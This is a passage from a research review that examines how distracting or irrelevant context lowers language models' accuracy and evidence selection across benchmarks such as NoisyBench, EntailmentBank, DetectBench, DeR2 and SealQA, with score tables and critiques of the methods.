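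The theory suggests that dividing all the scores by 0.9 before the model computes its attention should improve accuracy by favouring the gold passage, which has the highest scores. But when the researchers did this to Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell at every noise level. They think the change disrupted a model that had been trained without it. That is plausible, but it means they have shown only that the attention curve resembles the accuracy curve, not that one causes the other. The forced-choice formula also predicts that the first few distractors reduce accuracy the most, even when sensitivity stays the same, so we can't infer the cause from the shape of the curve.

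### Share, amount and length

At 128,000 tokens, 10% of the text has room for about 100 hard passages, more than would fit in a whole text of 8,000 tokens. The "first drop" in a text this long is therefore many passages, even though it is a small share of the text. At 4,000 tokens, 10% is about three passages, and adding them did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions (89.0 without them, 89.5 with them).

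The amount of hard text may therefore predict difficulty better than its share of the total. Every row in the next table has about 6,400 tokens of hard distractors, or roughly 50 passages, and only the amount of other text changes. The scores are again from Gao and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions.

| Total length | Share hard | Llama-3.1-8B, rest filler | Llama-3.1-8B, rest random passages | Qwen3-Next-80B, rest filler | Qwen2.5-7B, rest filler |
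|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80% | 80.5 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 66.5 |
| 16,000 | 40% | 79.5 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 67.5 |
| 32,000 | 20% | 79.5 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 58.5 |
| 64,000 | 10% | 77.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| 128,000 | 5% | 76.0 | 71.0 | 87.0 | 42.5 |

Qwen3-Next-80B did equally well whether hard distractors made up 80% of the distracting text or 5%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.5 points as the amount of filler grew and 12 points as the amount of random passages grew. The formula predicts this pattern. If the weaker distractors attract almost no attention, only the amount of hard text matters, but random passages attract more attention than filler, so they lower the score more. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit the pattern because it does poorly on the longest texts whatever they contain.

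This also helps explain why it made no difference at first which kind of distractor the researchers removed in the filtering experiments described earlier. One series began with 80% hard distractors and the other with 20%, and at 47,000 tokens the shares were 44% and 56%, so both series had stayed on the flat part of the curve. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the text while holding the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped.

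They conclude that a search system should avoid fetching hard distractors, since filtering them out later gains little. Their finding supports this advice only for pools that are already full of hard distractors, because a filter might remove them all from a short list with three or four.

Longer inputs also lower scores when the added text is harmless, as Du and colleagues found with blank padding. When filler-only texts grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B lost 1.5 points on Natural Questions and Llama-3.1-8B lost 2, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 and Llama-3.2-1B lost 20.5.

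A tester can't always divide a loss neatly between length and noise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.5 on short texts of filler and 32.5 on long texts of hard distractors, a loss of 52 points. Here are all four combinations:

| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All filler | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| All hard distractors | 74.0 | 32.5 |

Judging by the top row, length lowered the score by 16.5 points and the hard distractors then lowered it by another 35.5. Judging by the left column, the hard distractors lowered it by 10.5 points and length by 41.5. Neither division is correct, because the long text also contains about 30 times as many hard distractors as the short text.

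To control for length, a tester should replace text instead of adding it, and compare each noisy text to a neutral one with the same number of tokens. Testing several lengths, as in the table above, shows whether the effect of noise depends on length. The tester should use more than one kind of neutral text, since filler, blank space and random passages have different effects. The number of documents should also stay the same, given Levy and colleagues' results. The gold passage should appear in random positions, so that a longer text doesn't always put it further from the question.

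### Hard distractors against random ones

Noise levels don't form a simple scale. Hard distractors often lower scores more than random passages do, but the difference varies a great deal and is sometimes reversed. On TriviaQA at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.0 with filler, 93.5 with random passages and 77.5 with hard distractors, so nearly all of its loss came from the distractors' similarity to the question. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.0, 42.5 and 32.0, so most of its loss came from replacing filler with ordinary prose. On HotpotQA, random passages lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score as much as hard distractors did, and in some of the NoisyBench results random passages did more harm.

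*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) compared the two kinds of noise on a different task. The benchmark has 1,717 tasks in which a model uses a person's past conversations to write something longer, such as a plan or summary. In one experiment, the model always received every conversation it needed, along with up to 40 others. The others either resembled the needed ones in wording and subject or came from unrelated areas. Two language models compared each answer with one written from the needed conversations alone, on a scale where 100 means no loss of quality.

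| Model | 10 unrelated conversations | 10 similar conversations | 40 similar conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

Scores again fell steeply at first. About two similar conversations lowered each model's score by a quarter, while going from 10 to 40 lowered it by 1 to 6 points. With 40 unrelated conversations, the models scored around 57 to 60, so at 40 conversations, similar and unrelated noise had almost the same effect on the two larger models.

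In Qing and colleagues' tests with 10 distractors, unrelated conversations lowered scores by 29 to 33 points, and using similar conversations instead lowered them by only another 8 to 19. These results seem to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than the length of the text.

Part of the first drop may also come from the scoring. The researchers got the score with no distractors by having a model lightly reword the reference answer instead of having the tested model write a new one. A new answer could organise the same facts differently and lose points even without noise.

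Studies that report noise as a percentage of random documents are hard to compare because the same percentage can mean different amounts of noise. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) added random documents to search results for PopQA questions. At 50% noise, LLaMA3-8B lost 12.8 points with ordinary retrieval and 5.7 with their method, which adjusts how strongly each word of the answer depends on the documents.

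By contrast, *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) found only a marginal fall in F1 at 30%, 50% and 70% noise. Its system labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant before answering, so the result applies to a model with a filter. The system also starts from five documents per query, so 70% noise means adding only about 12 random ones. In a text of 128,000 tokens, 70% noise would be about 700 passages of noise.

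The curve can also bend the other way, with most of the drop at high noise levels. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) always gave the model ten documents and replaced gold ones with a mixture of noise, including false documents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 with no noise, 81.1 with 10%, 73.9 with 50%, 44.9 with 90% and 18.0 with 100%. The drop ratio is about 0.05, half of what a straight line would give, and replacing the last document alone lowered the score by 27 points.

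The difference arises because the gold documents in *Magic Mushroom* include reworded versions of one another, so losing one of ten hardly matters, but losing the last one removes the evidence altogether. The test therefore measures the effect of missing evidence as well as distraction. Another result isolates the harm done by noise. The same model scored 36.8 with no documents, about twice its score with ten noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested each type of noise separately and found that false documents did the most damage and unrelated ones the least.

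### Findings that noise helps

Some studies have found that noise can raise scores. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) examined three kinds of noise in retrieved documents and reported a benefit from one of them. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to seven kinds and introduced a benchmark, NoiserBench. Each question offers the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain".

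The most helpful noise was strings of random words, such as "history transform cover managed that hand black". Adding them to the gold evidence raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 86.6% to 89.9% for Llama3-8B and from 86.5% to 88.1% for Qwen2-7B. Off-topic documents raised it by 2.2 and 0.1 points respectively. Documents on the right topic that lacked the answer lowered it by 1.2 and 2.8 points, and false documents by 41 and 52.5 points.

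Wu and colleagues report that adding random words to one question set raised accuracy by an average of 7.5 points across eight models. Most of that gain comes from Llama2-13B, which went from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained about 2.4 points on average. With four options, 29.3% is close to guessing, so Llama2-13B was probably failing because of something other than poor reading, such as the prompt format, and the extra words happened to fix the problem.

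The researchers suggest that noise leads to clearer reasoning and tidier answers. When they compared outputs by hand, an average of 37 in 100 were clearer with noise and 31 without it. For format, the figures were 26 and 23. These differences are too small to explain much. The gains in accuracy are also small, but they are probably real, because they were statistically significant for both models the researchers tested for this.

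Later experiments mostly suggest that random documents hurt performance. Such documents lowered scores in *FIDES*, and unrelated conversations lowered them in *UTILMEM*. The best evidence that random text helps comes from Levy and colleagues, whose larger models did better with more random paragraphs. But the alternative in that test was longer extracts from the remaining articles, so the random text may only have been less harmful than what it replaced. None of these experiments used strings of random words, so they don't test the main NoiserBench result. For testers, this means a "low noise" condition isn't necessarily harder than a clean one.

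### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

All these results come from comparing scores. To find a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the errors go away. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *THE INTRUSION PATHWAY* with five fairly small models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is" after an added sentence. The table shows how the added sentence changes the model's raw score for "Berlin".

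| Added text | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the score of "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds against any word whose score stays the same fall to a third of what they were. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false statement about Munich. The sentence about Paris raised it, probably by showing what kind of answer was wanted. This is another way that text that doesn't contain the answer can raise a score.

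Kukreja and colleagues found that the score for "Berlin" fell mainly because certain attention heads passed on less from the question. At the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, these heads moved some of their attention from the question to the added sentence. They then passed on material about computers, but this had almost no direct effect on the score for "Berlin". The information that the model had built up about Germany remained almost unchanged.

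This fits the idea that distractors compete for a fixed total of attention, although here they take it from the question rather than from a gold passage. It also goes further than the attention formula, because the researchers intervened by blocking about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context at the last position. They chose the heads using simple factual prompts, then blocked the same heads on four other tasks. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors this recovered.

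| Task | Ten heads blocked | Internal state restored |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

For the last column, the researchers ran each problem without distractors, copied the model's internal state at the last position in one layer, and put it into the run with distractors. A high recovery is partly expected, because the copied state comes from a run in which the model often found the right answer. Blocking heads is stronger evidence, since it uses nothing from a clean run. Increasing the number of blocked heads to twenty, including some that the model also uses to read good evidence, lowered the average recovery to 30.5%.

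The models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. On most of the tasks, the models recovered at least half of the lost accuracy once a few attention heads stopped attending to the distractors, so that part of the loss wasn't due to an inability to solve the problems. Surface matching doesn't fully explain the loss either, because "Computers are useful" shares no words with the question about Germany and a word-overlap ranker would not have selected it.

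## Scoring the choice of evidence apart from the answer

A model can answer a question correctly by guessing or remembering the answer, without using the evidence that supports it. It can also select all the gold sentences but combine them wrongly and give the wrong answer. Scoring only the answer doesn't show whether the model selected the right evidence, so some researchers also ask for the evidence and score it separately.

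### Proof trees and a ladder of difficulty

In EntailmentBank, the benchmark by Dalvi and colleagues, a model must show how the supporting sentences lead to the answer as well as list them. Each of the 1,840 school science questions comes with a tree that shows these steps. The gold sentences are the leaves, which combine into intermediate conclusions and then into the answer at the root. In the boat puzzle, the sentences about Tomas and his vessel would give "Mara's brother sails only the Heron". Adding the sentence about the Heron's colour would give "The boat that Mara's brother sails is green".

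The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, and took a trained annotator about 20 minutes to draw. A model has to produce the whole tree at each of the benchmark's three noise levels, from the gold sentences alone to a full corpus of science facts.

Dalvi and colleagues score the leaves by evidence F1. A step counts as correct if it combines exactly the same statements as a step in the reference tree, and an intermediate conclusion counts if a language model judges its wording similar enough to the reference. A tree is perfect only if everything in it is correct. These were the results in 2021 for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on such trees:

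| What the model received | Leaf F1 | All leaves correct | Step F1 | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sentences only | 99.0 | 89.4% | 51.5 | 35.3% |
| Gold sentences and distractors | 89.1 | 48.8% | 41.4 | 25.6% |
| Full corpus | 39.9 | 3.8% | 7.4 | 2.9% |

Distractors lowered T5's leaf F1 by about 10 points. A model that submitted the whole pool would score only about 33, so T5 was clearly selecting evidence. But even when it had nothing to select, it built a perfect tree for only about a third of the questions, so most of its difficulty lay in combining the evidence.

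The drop at the third level is harder to interpret. The corpus was too long for T5 to read, so a search program passed it 25 sentences, which on average included only 66.1% of the gold sentences. *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of the gold sentences were missing for 68% of the questions. No model could therefore have built more than about 32% of the trees perfectly from those sentences, however well it ignored distractors.

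The scoring is also too strict. If the reference tree combines three sentences in one step and the model combines the same three in two valid steps, the model's leaf F1 is 100 and its step F1 is 0. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest level by hand, they accepted 58%, while about 36% passed the automatic scoring.

The system built by Hong and colleagues assembles a tree one step at a time and checks each step before continuing. It produced 37.0%, 28.0% and 8.6% perfect trees at the three levels. The improvement looks small at the first two levels, partly because the system never combines more than two statements in one step, so it scores zero on the 26% of questions whose reference trees do. Human judges found 70% of the system's individual steps at the second level valid, compared with 38% for a T5 model of similar size.

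*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) uses GPT-4 to rate each step in a tree, gives the tree the score of its weakest step, and marks answers separately. Because it doesn't compare trees to a single reference, it accepts any valid route to the answer, but the score depends on GPT-4's judgement.

### Finding clues in detective stories

In EntailmentBank, the gold sentences often share words with the question. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *DetectBench* from detective puzzles because they wanted evidence that a word search would miss. The benchmark has 3,928 multiple-choice questions with an average of 4.55 pieces of evidence each. GPT-4 rewrote the puzzles into a standard format, and people checked them.

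In one puzzle, someone has murdered an author. The building's administrator reports that a man hurried down from the author's floor, but says he can't tell whether the man entered the author's room. The intended solution is that only a person on that floor could have seen the man leave it, so the administrator is lying and is probably the murderer. But the administrator could have seen the man on the stairs, so a model that reasons carefully might be marked wrong on some of these puzzles.

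Two smaller sets of 300 questions are more difficult. The Hard set contains the puzzles with the longest texts, the most evidence and the longest chains of reasoning. For the Distract set, Gu and colleagues added identifying details such as names and clothing to random puzzles, and padded the puzzles with unrelated Wikipedia articles to an average of 10,779 tokens. In the table, the evidence score is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the model's quotations share with the reference evidence in the same order.

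| Who answered | Question set | Evidence score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ordinary | 64.7 | 74.1% |
| People | Hard | 65.1 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 44.4 | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Hard | 31.4 | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Distract | 11.6 | 36.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Hard | 6.5 | 28.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Distract | 3.1 | 26.4% |

The murder puzzle has four options. If that is typical, guessing would earn 25%, and both models scored close to that on the Hard set. On the Distract set, GPT-4 found far less of the evidence than on the Hard set but answered more questions correctly.

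Gu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the correct answer and asked for the evidence. Its answer score rose to 99.0%, as expected, but its evidence score rose only from 44.4 to 47.3, so having the answer hardly helped it find the clues. When they gave it the evidence instead, its answer score rose from 56.5% to 64.8%, which suggests that missing the clues explains only part of its errors. Even when it was given the evidence, its evidence score was only 65.4, about the same as the human score. A score in the sixties is therefore probably close to the practical maximum.

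The researchers report that models and prompts with higher evidence scores also tend to have higher answer scores. This may be because stronger models are better at both tasks. Within a single model, the two scores can move in opposite directions. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its answer score from 56.5% to 60.7% but lowered its evidence score from 44.4 to 31.4.

A guess among four suspects is often right. *TURNABOUTLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) makes guessing much harder. It gives the model lists of evidence and witness statements from courtroom scenes in the video games *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*, and the model has to name a piece of evidence and a statement that contradict each other. For example, a medical report that the victim was shot in the chest contradicts a witness who says the shot came from behind. The 306 scenes average about 21 pieces of evidence and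 6 statements, or roughly 120 possible pairs, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-R1, found a correct pair in 45.72% of scenes. When Yuan and colleagues removed the descriptions and left only the names of the characters and the evidence, the four models they tested averaged about 15%. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were guessing the item that sounded most likely. The 15% is a better baseline than 1% because it includes what a model can achieve from names alone.

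Yuan and colleagues also scored the evidence and the statement in each pair separately. Every model except GPT-4.1 chose the right evidence more often than the right statement. They explain this by saying that there are usually fewer pieces of evidence than statements, but they counted three or four times as many pieces of evidence. A guesser would therefore do much better on the statements. So the models must have had some real information about the evidence, though they often failed to connect it to the right statement.

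The larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, gained about 15 points when they received the full transcript of the case so far, which lengthened the average prompt from 1,686 words to 44,000. The smaller models got worse. The shorter prompts already included a relevant excerpt when a scene needed one, so the transcript was mostly extra material, but it may also have contained useful background.

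### Separating missing knowledge, extraction and noise

A low evidence score doesn't explain why a model missed the evidence. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, tried to separate the causes with a benchmark called DeR2. Doctoral students wrote questions based on recent theoretical papers and listed the concepts, such as theorems and formulas, that each answer requires. They then collected documents that explain those concepts, along with distractors on the same topic. Each model answered the questions in four conditions:

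- the question only
- the question and the needed concepts
- the question and the relevant documents
- the question, the relevant documents and the distractors

Subtracting one score from another gives three losses:

- knowledge loss = score with concepts − score with the question only
- extraction loss = score with concepts − score with relevant documents
- noise loss = score with relevant documents − score with distractors added

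The table shows five of the 14 models and the average for all 14.

| Model | Question only | Concepts | Relevant documents | With distractors | Knowledge loss | Extraction loss | Noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 16.7 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 17.8 | 13.5 | −1.2 |
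| Qwen3 Max | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| Average | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

On average, the extraction loss of 12.5 points and the noise loss of 11.7 points add up to the 24.2-point drop from the concepts condition to the one with distractors. The two losses must add up to the total drop because the score with relevant documents appears in both subtractions and cancels out. This would be true even if both losses had the same cause, so the sum doesn't show that they are separate.

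Testing that would require a fifth condition, in which the model receives the concepts together with the distractors. If distractors lower the score by the same amount whatever form the evidence takes, the average should be about 63.7 (75.4 minus 11.7). A much higher score would mean that distractors mainly hurt models that are still extracting the concepts from documents.

The existing results suggest that the losses are not independent. Twelve of the 14 models did better with the question alone than with the relevant documents and distractors. If the documents only added information, and the noise only hid some of it, no model should do worse with documents than without them. Ying and colleagues think that documents can make a model abandon reasoning that would have worked and fail to replace it with good reasoning based on the text. If so, some of the "noise loss" is the loss of answers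 that the models could have reached from memory.

Memory affects scores on this test. Each question entered the test only after a model without the concepts had failed it three times, yet the 14 models averaged 55.9% when given only the question. Many of their correct answers in the other conditions may therefore depend little on the documents.

Ying and colleagues also had a language model list the concepts that five of the models used in their written reasoning and compare them with the reference lists:

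| Condition | Concept precision | Concept recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | 0.28 | 55.2% |
| Relevant documents | 0.30 | 0.28 | 61.7% |
| With distractors | 0.30 | 0.28 | 48.8% |

The distractors lowered the answer score by 13 points but left the concept scores unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the drop comes from selecting the wrong evidence. However, the concept scores may be too crude to show a change in selection, since even models that received the concepts directly had a recall of only 0.69.

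Long documents are another complication, because the researchers cut the middle out of inputs over 30,000 characters. If that limit applied to all the documents together, adding distractors could have removed some of the gold evidence, and the noise loss would include the effect of that missing evidence. If it applied to each document, the relevant documents may have been incomplete in both conditions.

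Ying and colleagues use "retrieval loss" for two different quantities, so readers also need to check which one a reported figure refers to. In one place they define it as the extraction loss above, but in their results they use it for the full drop from the concepts condition to the one with distractors.

### Points lost and share kept

Which model looks more robust can also depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. In DeR2, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 12.0 points with distractors added, slightly fewer than the 12.3 that Kimi K2 Thinking lost. But Claude started from a lower score and kept 77% of it, while Kimi kept 81%.

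In *Bactrainus*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, adding irrelevant text in stages. The table gives the F1 scores of the models' answers.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.8 | 41.9 |
| Gold sentences | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Full gold paragraphs | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| Gold paragraphs and two hard distractors | 65.5 | 71.0 |
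| All paragraphs, usually ten | 57.2 | 58.6 |

The 70B model lost 21.4 points when given the full set of paragraphs instead of the gold sentences, and the 8B model lost 17.3. The 70B model also kept a smaller share of its clean score, 73% against 77%, so it was less robust by both measures. But it scored higher in every row, so someone choosing a model for a noisy search system would still prefer it, although its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.4.

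Both measures count answers that the models could have given without evidence. Subtracting the question-only scores leaves the benefit of the evidence. For the 8B model, this benefit fell from 44.8 points with gold sentences to 27.4 with all the paragraphs, so 61% of it remained. For the 70B model, only 44% remained. The larger model relied more on what it had learned in training, which hid some of the damage from the noise.

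Barati and colleagues then trained separate models to select the paragraphs, select the sentences and answer the question. Their best system found the right paragraphs almost every time, with an F1 of 98.2. It chose exactly the right set of sentences for 65.9% of questions and gave exactly the right answer for 75.1%. It did both for 51.7%. Nearly a third of its right answers therefore came with an imperfect set of sentences, compared with nearly three quarters for HotpotQA's original baseline model in 2018.

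If choosing exactly the right sentences were unrelated to answering correctly, both would happen on 49.5% of questions (0.751 × 0.659). The observed figure was 51.7%, so the two were barely associated. Many of the selection errors were probably harmless, such as including one sentence too many. Exact-set scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a model had the evidence it needed.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

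A model's written reasoning, often called its trace, may not show which evidence it used. GSM-DC's step scores already suggested that correct answers can accompany faulty steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens as problems get harder.

iGSM is a program that generates school arithmetic problems from graphs and includes some irrelevant sentences in them. A small model with 124 million parameters trained on iGSM problems that needed up to 15 operations, each with a valid trace that calculated only the necessary quantities. A program then checked every step of the traces the model wrote.

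| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. About half of those traces were unreadable to the checker or used names incorrectly. The other 384 had correct arithmetic and looked sound on their own, but they didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. A wrong quantity can still lead to the right answer if it equals the right one or if a later multiplication by zero removes its effect.

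An invalid trace can even help a model answer correctly. The researchers trained another model on traces in which the first 10% of the sentences were scrambled into a meaningless block. It learned to write such blocks, so none of its traces were valid, yet it answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 17.7% for a model trained to answer without a trace. The steps after the scrambled block presumably still helped.

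The original model almost never calculated an irrelevant quantity, but this was partly a habit from training, where every question asked about the last quantity in the chain of calculations. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of 20-operation problems and asked about a different quantity. Among correct answers, the share with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra calculations led towards the quantity in the original question. Still, more than 90% of the model's correct solutions contained no unnecessary calculations.

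These are very small models trained only on synthetic arithmetic, so the percentages can't be applied to large commercial models. An invalid trace means that neither a correct answer nor a tidy explanation is enough to establish which evidence produced the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model did no valid reasoning internally.

### Finding the evidence and still answering wrongly

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs of evidence selection. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, measured how much attention six open models gave to each sentence just before they began to answer. In the later layers, the gold sentences received much more attention than the others, even when the answer was wrong.

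The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen gold sentence (one marked as evidence) would receive more attention than a randomly chosen other sentence. Chance would be 50%. On HotpotQA, the figures were between 85% and 91% for the three families of models. The other three sets of questions have no marked evidence, so the researchers counted any sentence that contained a correct answer as gold, which makes those results less informative. Word matching could also explain part of the effect, and running a word-overlap ranker on the same sentences would measure how much.

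Liu and colleagues then used the attention to help the models. They marked the sentences that received at least half as much attention as the top one, told the model that the marked text was important, and asked the question again. On HotpotQA, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 58.9% to 68.5%. Asking the model to quote the relevant sentences and then marking those raised the score to 66.3% and took about six times as long. The model's attention was therefore a slightly better guide to the evidence than its quotations.

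The improvement suggests that some of the original errors happened after the model had found the evidence. This fits the results of Kukreja and colleagues, who recovered about half of the accuracy lost to distractors by changing what a few attention heads could read.

Marking the evidence also helped on the version of HotpotQA with distractors, where the distractors made the text about 15 times as long. The models still did clearly worse than with the gold text alone, although the method usually marked less than 10% of the text. Liu and colleagues say that little of the marked text came from distractors, but their paper has the placeholder "TK%" instead of a figure. Without that figure, it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors came from marking the wrong sentences and how many from misusing the right ones.

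## Repeated attempts, interaction and longer reasoning

Most of the tests so far give a model one attempt at each question. A model that fails might still succeed by trying again, looking for more evidence or reasoning for longer. These three approaches test different abilities, though studies often group them together as "more attempts" or "more compute".

| Kind of repetition | What changes | Example from the boat puzzle | What an improvement can mean |
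|---|---|---|---|
| Independent retries | Nothing: the model starts afresh | It answers five times, and one "green" is enough | The right answer is within reach, perhaps by luck |
| Retries after feedback | The model learns that its answer was wrong | It hears that "red" is wrong | It corrected its reasoning, or just crossed off an option |
| Gathering evidence | The model receives text it asked for | It asks which boat Tomas sails | It can tell what is missing |
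| Longer reasoning | The model writes more before answering | It goes over the eight sentences again | Its shorter reasoning was incomplete |

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction and warns that results are hard to compare when a study doesn't specify how the model used its computing budget.

A literature search found no benchmark that combines graded noise, scored evidence selection and repeated rounds, so the combination seems little tested. *CURATOR* (2026) comes close on noise and selection. It builds pools of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 sentences, and one version keeps exactly three gold sentences at every size. But it uses these pools to train a model to select evidence, not to test one over several rounds.

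### Questions that models kept getting wrong

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) selected questions based on models' repeated failures. They wrote factual questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. They tried each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions, and Llama-4-Scout, with and without web access. They included a question in the hardest set, SEAL-0, only if all these models failed it in each of 10 to 15 attempts. SEAL-0 has 111 questions, and a broader set called SEAL-Hard adds 143 that narrowly missed this criterion.

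This selection makes SEAL-0 unfair to the models that took part in it, as these scores with web search show:

| Model | Used to select questions? | SEAL-0 | SEAL-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| o3, high effort | No | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | No | 43.2 | 63.8 |

Qwen3-235B beats GPT-4.1 on SEAL-0 but loses to it on SEAL-Hard. GPT-4.1 still leads on SEAL-Hard, with 14.6, when both models use the same search method. GPT-4.1's score of zero on SEAL-0 reflects how the researchers chose the questions. The selection also biases SEAL-Hard, but in favour of the models used to choose the questions, because those it adds to SEAL-0 are presumably ones that at least one of these models got right at least once.

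Some questions may also have entered SEAL-0 by luck. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly would fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. GPT-5's score may be inflated because Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, so it could have found them online.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help on SEAL-0:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
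|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| o3 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |

The scores are too close together to support Pham and colleagues' suggestion that long reasoning over noisy search results amplifies irrelevant information. Each question is worth 0.9 points, so o4-mini's apparent decline is from seven correct answers to six and then five. The results show no dependable gain from extra reasoning, but they don't establish that it does harm.

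Independent retries helped much more. With five attempts at medium effort, and credit if any was right, o3-mini's score rose from 2.7% to 9% and o4-mini's from 5.4% to 16.2%. The models could sometimes reach the right answer, but longer reasoning didn't lead them to settle on it. The comparison overstates the practical benefit of retries because a user with five different answers, unlike the tester, has no reference answer to identify the correct one.

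A third set, LongSeal, places one gold document among hard distractors. Pham and colleagues collected up to 50 distractors per question but never used all 50 at once. These are the scores with 12, 20 and 30, when the gold document came first:

| Model | 12 distractors | 20 distractors | 30 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

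Most of the loss again comes early. The average prompt grew from 27,600 to 70,100 tokens, so part of the loss may come from length. The questions are hard even without noise, since GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% correctly and o3-mini 56.7% when given just the gold documents.

### Asking for evidence turn by turn

In the tests above, the tester or a search engine chooses what the model reads. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), the model has to ask for its evidence. The benchmark has 474 games, each run by a program that hides something the model must work out. In the simplest example, the program picks a number from 1 to 4. The model can ask whether the number is odd, greater than 2, or equal to a particular value. The model submits an answer when it is ready, and a wrong answer ends the game.

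Each game has five difficulty levels, which differ mainly in the number of possibilities to search. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 81.3% of games at the easiest level and 67.9% at the hardest, while Qwen3-Max fell from 58.7% to 32.3%. Noise is a separate test with two settings, on and off. When it is on, irrelevant sentences are added to the rules and meaningless fragments to the program's replies.

| Model | Clean | With noise | With the previous game left in the prompt |
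|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7 | 40.3 | 44.4 |

Noise inside the current game lowered scores by 1 to 6 points, but a whole finished game at the start of the prompt did not lower them. The models could ignore a large block of old material with a clear boundary more easily than small irrelevant pieces mixed into the evidence.

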